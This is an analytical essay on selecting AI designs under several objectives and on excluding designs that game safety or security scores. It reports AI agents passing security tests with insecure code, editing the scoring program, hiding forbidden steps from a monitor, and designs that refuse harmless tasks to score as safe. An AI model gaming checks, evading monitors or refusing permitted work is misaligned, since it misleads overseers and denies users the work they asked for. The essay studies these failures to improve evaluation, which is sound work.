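Keeping a large archive isn't enough if the selection rule ranks it by a misleading score. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly improve programs that check permissions before acting. Partway through, they introduced a new kind of permission that made some of the earlier shortcuts unsafe. Selecting by stored scores kept unsafe programs in 22 of 48 runs, although each of those archives also held a correct program. Selecting by current tests yielded a fully correct program in all 48 runs, judged on the main test suite. The unsafe programs had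 passed the earlier tests legitimately, so this is not gaming, but a rule that relies on a gamed score would fail in the same way.

Measures of a front's size can even count gaming as progress. A common one is *hypervolume*, which for two objectives is the area between the front and a reference point, usually zero on both. With $n$ designs on the front, sorted from most to least capable, it is

$$HV = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (c_k - c_{k+1})\,s_k$$

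where $c_k$ and $s_k$ are the capability and safety scores of design $k$, and $c_{n+1}$ is 0. Among the three GPQA designs, the capability-first and gamed designs form the capability-safety front, and its hypervolume is

$$(39.2 - 31.2) \times 52.0 + 31.2 \times 95.2 = 3{,}386$$

Without the gamed design, the hypervolume would be $39.2 \times 52.0 = 2{,}038$, so the gamed design increases it by 66%. Measuring capability from the guessing score of 25 reduces the increase to 36%. A paper that reported only hypervolume would present this as a much better search.

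The argument's weak point is that it assumes the search will find a way to game the score. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable score is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty rewards for nine settings, and agents exploited them in five.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their builders, many by exploiting a loophole in an objective. The collection is good evidence that gaming occurs across many kinds of AI research, but it can't show how often, because people remember and submit the striking cases.

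### What happens to objectives that nobody measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. Higher is better for every attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point raising one means lowering another.

They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

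Their stronger result is that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes the objective includes. It needs several conditions:

- The objective stays fixed, and the machine pursues it as far as resources allow.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the possible states that are at least as good as any given level form a closed and bounded set.)

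The last condition holds, for example, when three things are true. The benefit each attribute brings per unit of resources keeps falling towards zero as the attribute increases. Total benefit and total resource use are sums over the individual attributes. Increasing any attribute always takes more than a negligible amount of resources.

They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each attribute. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, the machine raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

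The theorem doesn't apply directly to a scaffold search, because helpfulness can't fall below zero on a test and 20 generations are unlikely to push any objective to its limit. Early in a search, some changes may also improve every objective at once, as Yu and colleagues found with coding agents. The model is more useful for predicting where losses will appear once those improvements run out. The GPQA run left out helpfulness as an objective, and the gamed design lost a great deal of it.

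### Which rules are most exposed

One way to compare rules is by how much capability a gamed design can give up and still win. Suppose an honest design scores 50 on safety and a gamed version of it scores 95. The table gives the capability the gamed version must exceed to beat the honest one.

| Selection rule | Honest design has 40 capability | Honest design has 80 capability |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order, safety first | Wins even at 0 | Wins even at 0 |
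| Most capable above a safety floor of 90 | Wins even at 0 | Wins even at 0 |
| Sum | Wins even at 0 | 35 |
| Distance to the ideal point | Wins even at 0 | 35 |
| Product, baselines of zero | 21 | 42 |
| Max-min | 40 | 50 |
| Most capable above a safety floor of 50 | 40 | 80 |

A safety-first priority order and a high floor are the most exposed. Both can eliminate every honest design before capability counts at all.

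A sum is vulnerable to gaming because every extra safety point counts in full. In the first column, the gamed version's 45-point gain is larger than the honest design's entire capability score, so the gamed version would win even with zero capability. The same happens with distance to the ideal point, because the gamed score sets the ideal safety level and the honest design falls short of it. A product is more resistant because it approaches zero as capability does.

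Under max-min, a higher safety score helps a design only while safety is its lowest score. A design with a capability of 40 therefore gains nothing from gaming. With a capability of 80, the honest design's lowest score is safety, and the gamed version can lose almost 30 points of capability and still win. So max-min is most vulnerable to gaming when a team's designs are capable but unsafe, which is when the team most needs a reliable safety score.

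A low floor gives the least reward for gaming among designs that already pass it, but a few false points can still make a large difference to a design just below it. The drawback of a low floor is that it also gives no credit for real safety gains above it.

These differences between the rules arise only when gaming one objective worsens another measured objective. A design that games every measured objective at once will win under any of the rules.

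### A perfect score with insecure code

Yu and colleagues produced such a design while testing a variant of their search for better coding scaffolds. The resulting scaffold scored 100% on functionality, security and joint success across the 30 SecRepoBench search tasks, while the starting scaffold had a joint success rate of 46.7%. When they read the code the new scaffold had written, they found that it was not secure.

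The search had access to detailed output from the tests and kept changes based on those same tests, so it found a way to satisfy them without the security they were meant to check. This happened even though Yu and colleagues ran the tests in isolation and prevented the search from altering the scoring files.

With perfect scores on both objectives, this scaffold would dominate every scaffold that scores lower on either one. The front would contain only this design and have a hypervolume of 1, the maximum when scores run from 0 to 1. One of Yu and colleagues' ordinary searches reached a hypervolume of 0.537.

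The case is useful because both scores came from running the code, so the gaming can't be blamed on a language model grading too generously, as researchers often do. Scoring joint success removes the reward for refusing, but it didn't help here because the security test itself gave the wrong result for the code.

Yu and colleagues also measured how much of each method's security gain carried over to new tasks. One rival method was the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. For this comparison, it used a single reward that combined functionality and security. The table shows security gains over the starting scaffold, in percentage points.

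| Benchmark and method | Search tasks | New tasks, same kind | New tasks, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench, single reward | +20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SecRepoBench, Yu and colleagues' method | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 |
| BaxBench, single reward | +10.7 | 0.0 | +3.6 |
| BaxBench, Yu and colleagues' method | +21.4 | +14.3 | +10.7 |

On SecRepoBench, the shifted tasks involve crash types that did not appear during the search. The single-reward method gained the equivalent of six extra secure tasks out of 30 on the search set, but none on the shifted set. Yu and colleagues' method kept 55% of its gain on the shifted set, and 50% on BaxBench.

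The rival's failure looks more like overfitting than the soft form of reward hacking that Yu and colleagues describe. They found that several of its scaffolds had built-in assumptions about which bugs the search tasks contained. These assumptions were right often enough that some of the security gain on those tasks was probably real. But the gain disappeared on new tasks of the same kind, which is the kind of failure a held-out set is designed to reveal.

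The comparison is weaker evidence about the single reward itself, because the two methods also differ in how they edit scaffolds and plan each task. A further test by Yu and colleagues suggests that both differences matter. They kept the objectives and budget fixed and measured joint success on the two sets of new tasks, where the starting scaffold averaged 43.3%. A search that rewrote the whole scaffold at once averaged 35.0%. Editing tools, skills and control logic separately raised the average to 58.3%, and planning each task raised it to 76.7%. The security gains do clearly show that the size of a gain on the search set is a poor predictor of how much will remain elsewhere. A team choosing by search scores alone would have overestimated both methods, and the rival by much more.

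### Agents that gamed less over time

Selection does not always favour gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that gaming decreased when agents were selected repeatedly on a single number. The system rewrote a research agent's code 99 times over eight days and kept only the seven rewrites that raised the agent's grade.

Srikanth and colleagues then measured gaming on a kind of task that was not used in the selection. Each agent had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, and it could see how fast each program ran on its own. The researchers then used the programs in training real models to see whether the speedup lasted. They counted a program as gamed if it was more than 2% faster on its own but lost over half of its speedup in real use, or crashed.

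| Agent | Gaming rate |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| After 47 rewrites | 39% |
| After 85 rewrites | 32% |
| Agent built by people | 39% |

The rates come from 38 combinations of program and model, so the fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine combinations. That is large enough to take seriously, but all the agents come from one run, and another run might not show the same fall. Some of the programs may also have failed for reasons other than gaming, since code that runs fast alone can slow down inside a larger system.

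The grading method probably explains much of the difference from the earlier cases. An agent saw one set of scores while working on a task, but its grade came from hidden data, so exploiting the visible score without improving the hidden one gave it no advantage in selection. The final agent's instructions also included a reminder that hidden data would decide its score and a direction to prefer solutions that generalise. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which of the rewrites reduced gaming.

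The result is good evidence that a single grade does not inevitably lead to gaming. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that selection rewards gaming when the score used for selection is easy to game, because hidden data made this grade harder to game. Held-out questions, by contrast, did not lower the score of AgentBreeder's gamed design.

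## Rules for excluding gamed designs

AgentBreeder's gamed design kept its high safety score on fresh questions, so a team needs another basis for excluding it. An *exclusion rule* removes designs that a team judges to have gamed an objective, either before or after ranking. The team can judge this by reading the outputs, setting a minimum score for a third measure, checking how much of a gain remains on held-out items, or asking a language model to assess each change. It can also keep all the designs and drop the gamed objective. Any of these rules can discard something legitimate, and a search that optimises against one for long enough may produce gamed designs that pass it.

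### Reading the outputs

Yu and colleagues read the code of their scaffold with perfect scores and found that it was insecure. Reading code can catch kinds of gaming that nobody anticipated, which a fixed threshold can't do.

Blatant gaming takes very little reading. If a design misbehaves in a share $p$ of its outputs, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen outputs include at least one bad one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

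If a design gives a stock refusal to half of all ordinary questions, someone who reads five outputs has a 97% chance of seeing one. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one output in a hundred, they have to read about 300. They also have to recognise the fault, which takes a specialist if the fault is insecure code.

Readers can also be too suspicious. Someone who already distrusts a design will probably count an ordinary refusal against it. A team can limit this by mixing outputs from all the finalists, hiding which design produced each one, and agreeing beforehand on what counts as gaming. The team needs to read more than the winner's outputs, because excluding the winner promotes a runner-up that nobody has checked. In the GPQA run, the runner-up on capability plus safety is the capability-first design, and its helpfulness score is nearly as low as the gamed design's.

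If the readers' verdicts feed back into the search, the search will start to favour outputs that merely look right. Reading the finalists' outputs after the search has ended avoids this.

### A floor on a third measure

Suppose a team ranks the three GPQA designs by the sum of capability and safety, but first excludes any design below a helpfulness floor.

| Helpfulness floor | Designs that pass | Winner on capability plus safety |
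|---|---|---|
| Up to 49.6 | All three | Gamed |
| Above 49.6, up to 57.6 | Capability-first, reported | Capability-first |
| Above 57.6, up to 86.8 | Reported | Reported |
| Above 86.8 | None | None |

Each of the three designs wins at some floor. The middle range of floors is the least trustworthy, because the gamed and capability-first designs differ by 20 questions out of 250, and chance could produce a gap of about 22. A floor of 55 therefore separates the two designs on weak evidence. A floor between 65 and 80 is much easier to defend, since it lies well outside the error bars of all three scores.

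TruthfulQA is a doubtful measure of helpfulness. A design loses points both for repeating a popular myth and for refusing to answer, so we can't tell from the scores how often the gamed design (49.6) or the capability-first design (57.6) refused. A design could also do well on TruthfulQA while refusing every harmless request that mentions poisons or passwords. The refusal rate on harmless requests worded like harmful ones would be a better basis for a floor on helpfulness. But those rates vary so much between tests that the choice of test could determine which designs pass.

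TruthfulQA separated the designs in this case, probably because the search never optimised it. If the floor had applied during the search, the search would have kept designs that only just met it. A design can meet the floor by recognising general-knowledge questions and answering only those.

*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies floors throughout a search. It evolves scaffolds that protect agents from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. A new scaffold can become the parent of later ones only if it keeps at least 80% of the starting scaffold's successes on every measure of usefulness. Scaffolds that fail this test stay in the archive as examples of what not to do.

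Wang and colleagues use three such measures on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. Two of them count the ordinary tasks the agent completes, one without attacks and one under attack. The third tests whether the agent can carry out each attacker's goal when the user legitimately requests it. An agent that stops an attack only because it can no longer perform that kind of action will fail this third test, so the test is much better matched to the safety score than TruthfulQA is.

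The table gives some of their results with GPT-4o-mini. The last column applies the 80% floors (22, 23 and 162 successes) to rival defences as well as to the evolved scaffold.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks (of 60) | Direct requests (of 28) | Tasks under attack (of 560) | Successful attacks (of 560) | Meets the floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 27 | 28 | 202 | 282 | Yes |
| Evolved scaffold | 28 | 25 | 219 | 17 | Yes |
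| Repeating the user's request | 25 | 27 | 211 | 177 | Yes |
| ROPE | 18 | 24 | 166 | 24 | No |
| AgentWatcher | 23 | 28 | 53 | 0 | No |
| CaMeL | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | No |

AgentWatcher, CaMeL and two versions of a defence called MELON stopped every attack, so a team that ranked by safety alone would have had to choose among them. CaMeL completed none of the users' tasks. Their developers built all four to block attacks, not to game the safety score, but the defences were too restrictive for these tasks with this model. A usefulness floor removes a useless design whatever the cause, so the team doesn't have to prove gaming.

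Excluding ROPE is more debatable. It cut successful attacks from 282 to 24 but missed the floor for ordinary tasks by four. A company that handles sensitive data might reasonably prefer it to the starting scaffold.

An 80% floor also lets a search give up as much as a fifth of the original usefulness. On another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the evolved scaffold reduced unsafe responses from 82.6% to 62.0%, but its helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%. That is above the floor of 43.9%, and Wang and colleagues describe it in their abstract as retaining helpfulness, but it is a loss of about an eighth. They did not run the search without its floors, so we can't tell from their results how much gaming the floors prevented.

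On the GPQA designs, the same floors would be loose for capability and strict for helpfulness. AgentBreeder's step-by-step seed scored 31.2 on GPQA, so the capability floor would be 80% of that, or 25.0. Random guessing scores about the same, so this floor would exclude almost no designs. The seed scored 86.8 for helpfulness, which gives a floor of 69.4, and only the reported design passes it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, researchers at Anthropic, use a statistical floor instead. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents invent training methods to fix ten failings of small language models, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They disqualify any method that clearly damages the model's general ability, whatever its safety score. A method fails if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics)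 or IFEval (following instructions) lies entirely below the original model's.

That is quite lenient, because on a 250-question test with scores near 50%, a model could lose about 12 points and still pass. A shorter test would allow a larger loss. These tests would expose a model that refused everything but would probably miss one that refused only harmless questions about drugs or weapons.

A team can also exclude individual runs instead of whole designs. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) search for simulated users whose behaviour makes agents fail. The easy way to make an agent fail is to create a user who makes the task impossible, for instance by getting the facts wrong. They audited 872 conversations from an existing benchmark and found serious errors by the simulated user in 28%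 of them.

Their search therefore rejects a new simulated user if too many of the agent's failures come from such errors. It then compares the remaining candidates by dominance. In the final tests, at most 2.5% of the agents' failed runs contained a serious user error, compared with up to 21.4% for other ways of creating difficult users. This kind of check works well when somebody can define a valid run independently of the score.

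### A limit on the gap between search and held-out scores

A team could exclude any design that keeps less than half of its search-set gain on held-out tasks. This rule would exclude designs that scored well through overfitting or luck, but not AgentBreeder's gamed design.

Yu and colleagues' method would pass this limit on the shifted tasks of both benchmarks, and the four rival methods they tested would fail. The rivals kept between none and 34% of their security gains, apart from one that optimised only functionality and ended up less secure than the starting scaffold. But Yu and colleagues' method is right at the limit on BaxBench, where its gain was equivalent to six of 28 tasks on the search set and three on the shifted set. One task fewer on the shifted set would have cut the share it kept to a third and excluded the best method in the comparison.

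Because scores are noisy, a tight limit on how far a design's score may drop on held-out items can exclude designs that were not gamed. If 200 equally good designs are each scored on 250 items, the top scorer loses nearly nine points on average when retested, from the optimiser's curse alone. A five-point limit would therefore exclude most such winners even if none had overfitted. Scores may also drop because the held-out items are harder. Comparing each design's gain over the starting design on both sets, as Yu and colleagues do, largely corrects for this.

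A larger problem arises when a team uses the held-out set repeatedly. If it excludes a design for its held-out score, picks another and checks again, it is selecting on the held-out set. Chen and colleagues avoid this with three levels of testing. Their agents receive scores on three to five safety benchmarks for each failing. The researchers then use another benchmark, which the agents are never told about, to decide which of the leading methods to test further. The final test is Petri, an automated audit that puts the model through adversarial conversations, and the researchers don't use its scores to choose a method.

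For all ten failings, the method with the best search score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues found no such generalisation when the agents optimised a single benchmark. Using several dissimilar safety tests during the search may therefore prevent some of the gaming that an exclusion rule would otherwise have to detect.

### A model that judges each change

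In Yu and colleagues' search, a language model judges every proposed edit to a scaffold before the edited scaffold runs on any tasks. The judge receives the edit and the reason for it, and returns a risk of overfitting between 0 and 1. The program rejects the edit if the risk is above a threshold. Yu and colleagues withhold the records of failed tasks from the judge, because a judge given the record of a real failure can justify any edit that fixes it.

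To calibrate the judge, they make copies of five accepted scaffolds and plant a single fault in each copy. There are 11 kinds of fault. In the crudest, the scaffold lists search-set tasks by name and handles them separately. In another, the number of retries is tuned to the search set. In one of the subtlest, the scaffold avoids any code that the security test's attack can reach, even when the program needs that code to work. They also make four harmless edits that look suspicious, such as naming a general-purpose tool after the benchmark, to check whether the judge rejects good changes because of how they look.

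It isn't obvious whether a subtle edit is really an overfit, so the procedure tests it. If $C$ is the original scaffold and $C^+$ the edited copy, the *generalisation gap* is

$$\Delta = \big(s_{\text{search}}(C^+) - s_{\text{search}}(C)\big) - \big(s_{\text{held-out}}(C^+) - s_{\text{held-out}}(C)\big)$$

where $s$ is the joint success rate on each set. An overfit raises the search score without raising the held-out score, so its gap is large. A harmless edit should have a gap near zero.

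Yu and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell how well the judge works. The researchers also thought of the faults themselves, so a judge could catch all of them and still miss a new trick. Yu and colleagues point out that a judge from the same model family as the model proposing changes may share its blind spots.

Chen and colleagues found direct evidence that agents will try to get past such a judge. In their study, one monitor read the code for each training method and approved it only if it used no benchmark data and no help from a stronger model. Another checked the code against the agent's written description. The researchers examined 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded 2.4%, or about 38, for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and some had built training data to imitate the benchmark. Others had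 hidden a forbidden step so that the monitor would approve the code. The 2.4% includes only the cheating the researchers detected.

Where a team can define a forbidden action exactly, a mechanical check is better than a judge. Yu and colleagues' program rejects any scaffold that is missing one of its parent's self-tests, because deleting a test is the easiest way to stop failing it. The program also restores the scoring files after every edit. When they turned off the protections in an experiment, the agent immediately edited the scoring program, and the run reported 100% on every measure.

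### Dropping the gamed objective

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, remove objectives instead of designs. They train an image generator on four automatic scores of image quality, and the generator can exploit each score in a different way. When used to predict which of two images people will prefer, CLIP is right 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP about 88% each.

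Every 100 training steps, GPT-4o compares the generator's images with examples of the damage that over-optimising each score causes. At step 200 it found the garish colours and vertical stripes typical of over-optimising HPS, so the system dropped HPS and went back to the version from step 100. At step 600 it found the pixelated textures typical of over-optimising CLIP, so the system dropped that score too and went back to step 500. Training then continued on ICT and HP.

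Unlike Wang and colleagues, Ba and colleagues tested their system with and without its exclusion rule. Without the GPT-4o checks, 7.4% of images beat the original generator's on all four scores, and 7.2% were worse on all four. Adding the checks raised the first figure to 14.9% and lowered the second to 4.3%. In a separate test on 200 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time, though that figure doesn't separate missed damage from false alarms.

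The finished generator did less well on the scores it had dropped. It beat the original on CLIP for only 43.6% of prompts and on HPS for 61.7%, compared with 88.3% on HPS for a generator trained on that score alone. Human raters still preferred its images to the original's in 76% of comparisons and to the HPS-trained generator's in 74%, which suggests that the dropped scores were poor predictors of what people liked.

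Dropping the safety score would also exclude the gamed GPQA design. Each of the other two designs is more capable and more helpful, so both dominate it once safety no longer counts. But then a design could win no matter how dangerous it was. Ba and colleagues could drop HPS because HP is also a measure of human preference, and a better one. A team that drops a gamed safety score needs a replacement that is harder to game.

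### Why removing one design can reorder the others

Excluding the gamed design sometimes changes more than expected. When all three objectives are rescaled to the range of the three GPQA designs and added up, the reported design scores 1.70, the capability-first design 1.28 and the gamed design 1.00. Excluding the gamed design means rescaling the objectives to the range of the remaining two designs and adding them up again.

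| Design | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reported | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The capability-first design wins, although neither design's scores have changed and the excluded design was in last place.

With all three designs, the reported design's 29.2-point lead on helpfulness counted as 0.78, and its deficits of 2.4 points on capability and 2.8 on safety counted as 0.30 and 0.06. With two designs left, the range on each measure shrinks to the gap between them, so every lead counts as exactly 1, whether it is seven SaladData questions or 73 TruthfulQA questions.

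Decision analysts call this *rank reversal*. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear criticized the analytic hierarchy process for it in 1983. This popular method scores options by comparing them in pairs, and they showed that adding a copy of one option could change which of the original options came first.

Several selection rules have the same weakness. The table compares the winners on all three objectives before and after excluding the gamed design.

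| Rule | Winner with the gamed design | Winner without it | Do the other two swap places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | Gamed | Reported | No |
| Sum, rescaled by range | Reported | Capability-first | Yes |
| Product, baselines of zero | Reported | Reported | No |
| Max-min on raw scores | Capability-first | Capability-first | No |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky, baselines of zero | Gamed | Reported | Yes |
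| Distance to the ideal point, raw | Gamed | Reported | No |
| Distance to the ideal point, rescaled by range | Reported | Capability-first | Yes |

Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, removing the gamed design changes the choice from the capability-first design to the reported one, the reverse of the change under the rescaled sum. With the gamed design included, the best safety score is 95.2, and the capability-first design reaches a slightly larger share of it than the reported design does. Without the gamed design, the best safety score is 52.0 and both designs are close to it, so the choice depends on helpfulness.

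Keeping the gamed design in the set to preserve the original ranking would be no better, because a score the team has rejected as false would still influence the result. That score, 95.2, widens the safety range, which is why the reported design's safety deficit looked so small.

The remedy is to fix the scales before scoring any designs. For example, capability could run from 25 (random guessing) to 65 (the score of human experts on GPQA), and safety and helpfulness from 0 to 100. The totals are then 1.655 for the reported design, 1.603 for the gamed one and 1.451 for the capability-first one. Excluding a design doesn't change the other totals. Fixed scales still imply an exchange rate, here 2.5 points of safety for one of capability, which someone has to justify. They also don't stop gaming, since the gamed design came close to winning.

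### Filtering before or after drawing the front

The order in which a team draws the Pareto front and removes gamed designs can matter even when nobody rescales the scores. Suppose three ungamed designs have capability and safety scores of (80, 40), (70, 65) and (50, 85), and a gamed design has scores of (72, 95). The gamed design dominates the second and third designs, so the front consists of the first design and the gamed one. If the team removes the gamed design after drawing the front, only the first design is left, which is the least safe of the three ungamed designs. If the team removes the gamed design before drawing the front, all three ungamed designs are on it.

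The GPQA run is a starker case because its capability-safety front consists of the capability-first and gamed designs. If a team draws this front and then applies a helpfulness floor of 60, no designs remain, but if it applies the floor first, it keeps the reported design.

Filtering before computing the Pareto front keeps every design that filtering afterwards would keep, because a design that is undominated in the full set is also undominated in any subset that contains it. The two orders give the same result when the filter only sets floors on the objectives that define the front, because anything that dominates a design that passes the floors also passes them. The order matters when the filter uses something else, such as a separate helpfulness test or a person's reading of the outputs.

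During a search the damage can be permanent, unless the team keeps every scored design on file, as Wang and colleagues do.

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) presents FATE, a training method for agents. FATE collects tasks on which a model failed and asks the same model for eight corrected attempts at each. Automatic checks score every attempt from 0 to 1 on security, usefulness, avoiding needless refusals, and valid use of tools. FATE then removes attempts that score below the minimums on the last three measures, finds the Pareto front of the rest, and trains the model on the best-balanced attempts from that front.

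In one example, a user asks an assistant to summarise some calendar invitations and mark a reminder as reviewed. The reminder mentions account security, and the assistant refuses the whole task. The attempt scored 0.95 for security but 0.10 for usefulness and 0 for avoiding needless refusals. For harmless tasks, the floors are 0.70 for usefulness and 0.80 for avoiding needless refusals, so an attempt like this could not become a training example. For harmful requests, where refusing is correct, the usefulness floor drops to 0.20. A single floor for every kind of task would either let bad refusals through or remove good ones.

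All of FATE's floors are on objectives that also define its front, so applying them after finding the front would have left the same attempts. The order does matter in the later stage of Wang and colleagues' search, which adds newly evolved attacks, because completing the task under those attacks is a requirement but not one of the front's objectives.

Yin and colleagues tested several variants on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All figures are percentages.

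| Version | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.2 | 13.2 | 71.9 |
| Attempts chosen by security alone | 55.2 | 28.6 | 14.1 |
| No score for needless refusals | 55.8 | 30.2 | 15.6 |
| Looser floors | 58.6 | 42.1 | 20.3 |
| Standard floors | 54.0 | 39.2 | 12.5 |
| Stricter floors | 51.8 | 33.4 | 10.9 |

Choosing attempts by security alone produced a model with almost the same security as the full method, but it completed far fewer tasks, as one would expect if the selection favored refusals. The floors are meant to protect usefulness, but surprisingly, tightening them made the model safer and less useful. Yin and colleagues suggest that strict floors leave too little variety among the training examples.

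The variant that chose attempts by security alone removed both the floors and the Pareto front. No variant removed only the floors, so the study doesn't isolate their contribution. The published results for a version with no checking of attempts and a version with a quarter of the usual checks are also identical to three decimal places on all four reported measures. Such a match would be very unlikely for two different experiments, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between the variants.

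### Is exclusion just discretion?

A sceptic could say that excluding a design after seeing the results is no different from choosing the selection rule after seeing them, because a researcher who dislikes the winner can call it gamed and move on to the next design. The GPQA run shows how much freedom a researcher has to influence which design wins, since helpfulness floors of 45, 55 and 65 all sound reasonable but produce three different winners.

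An exclusion is more suspect when it benefits the people who make it, for example by removing a competitor's entry. Rosser and Foerster's exclusion lowered their own headline figure, so self-interest probably doesn't explain it. Chen and colleagues compared their AI agents with ideas collected from 28 human researchers, and gave a score of zero to any idea that failed the capability check. This made the agents look better. But they also plot the safety scores that those ideas would have had without the check, so readers can judge the comparison themselves.

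The best answer to the sceptic is to write down the exclusion criterion and report results with and without the exclusion. The criterion should name the measure, the threshold, the number of test items and the scales to use afterwards, and it should apply to every design, including rivals and runners-up. For example, "We excluded every design that scored below 80% of the step-by-step seed's score on TruthfulQA, using 250 questions" meets most of these conditions, despite the weaknesses of TruthfulQA, while "We excluded designs that gamed the safety score" meets none. Writing the criterion before the search is better still, as with any selection rule.

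A written criterion can't cover every gamed design. Yu and colleagues' insecure scaffold, for example, would have passed any usefulness floor. A team has to exclude such a design after the fact, because it would be absurd to publish it as the winner just because the criterion didn't rule it out. Yu and colleagues instead published the perfect scores with an explanation of why they were false.

Publishing both results also lets readers see the effect of the exclusion. In the GPQA run, the gamed design has the highest sum of capability and safety, at 126.4, but under the 80% criterion the reported design wins with 86.0. A reader who thinks the gamed design was merely cautious can see that the team gave up 46 points of measured safety by excluding it, and can use the helpfulness scores to judge whether that was right.
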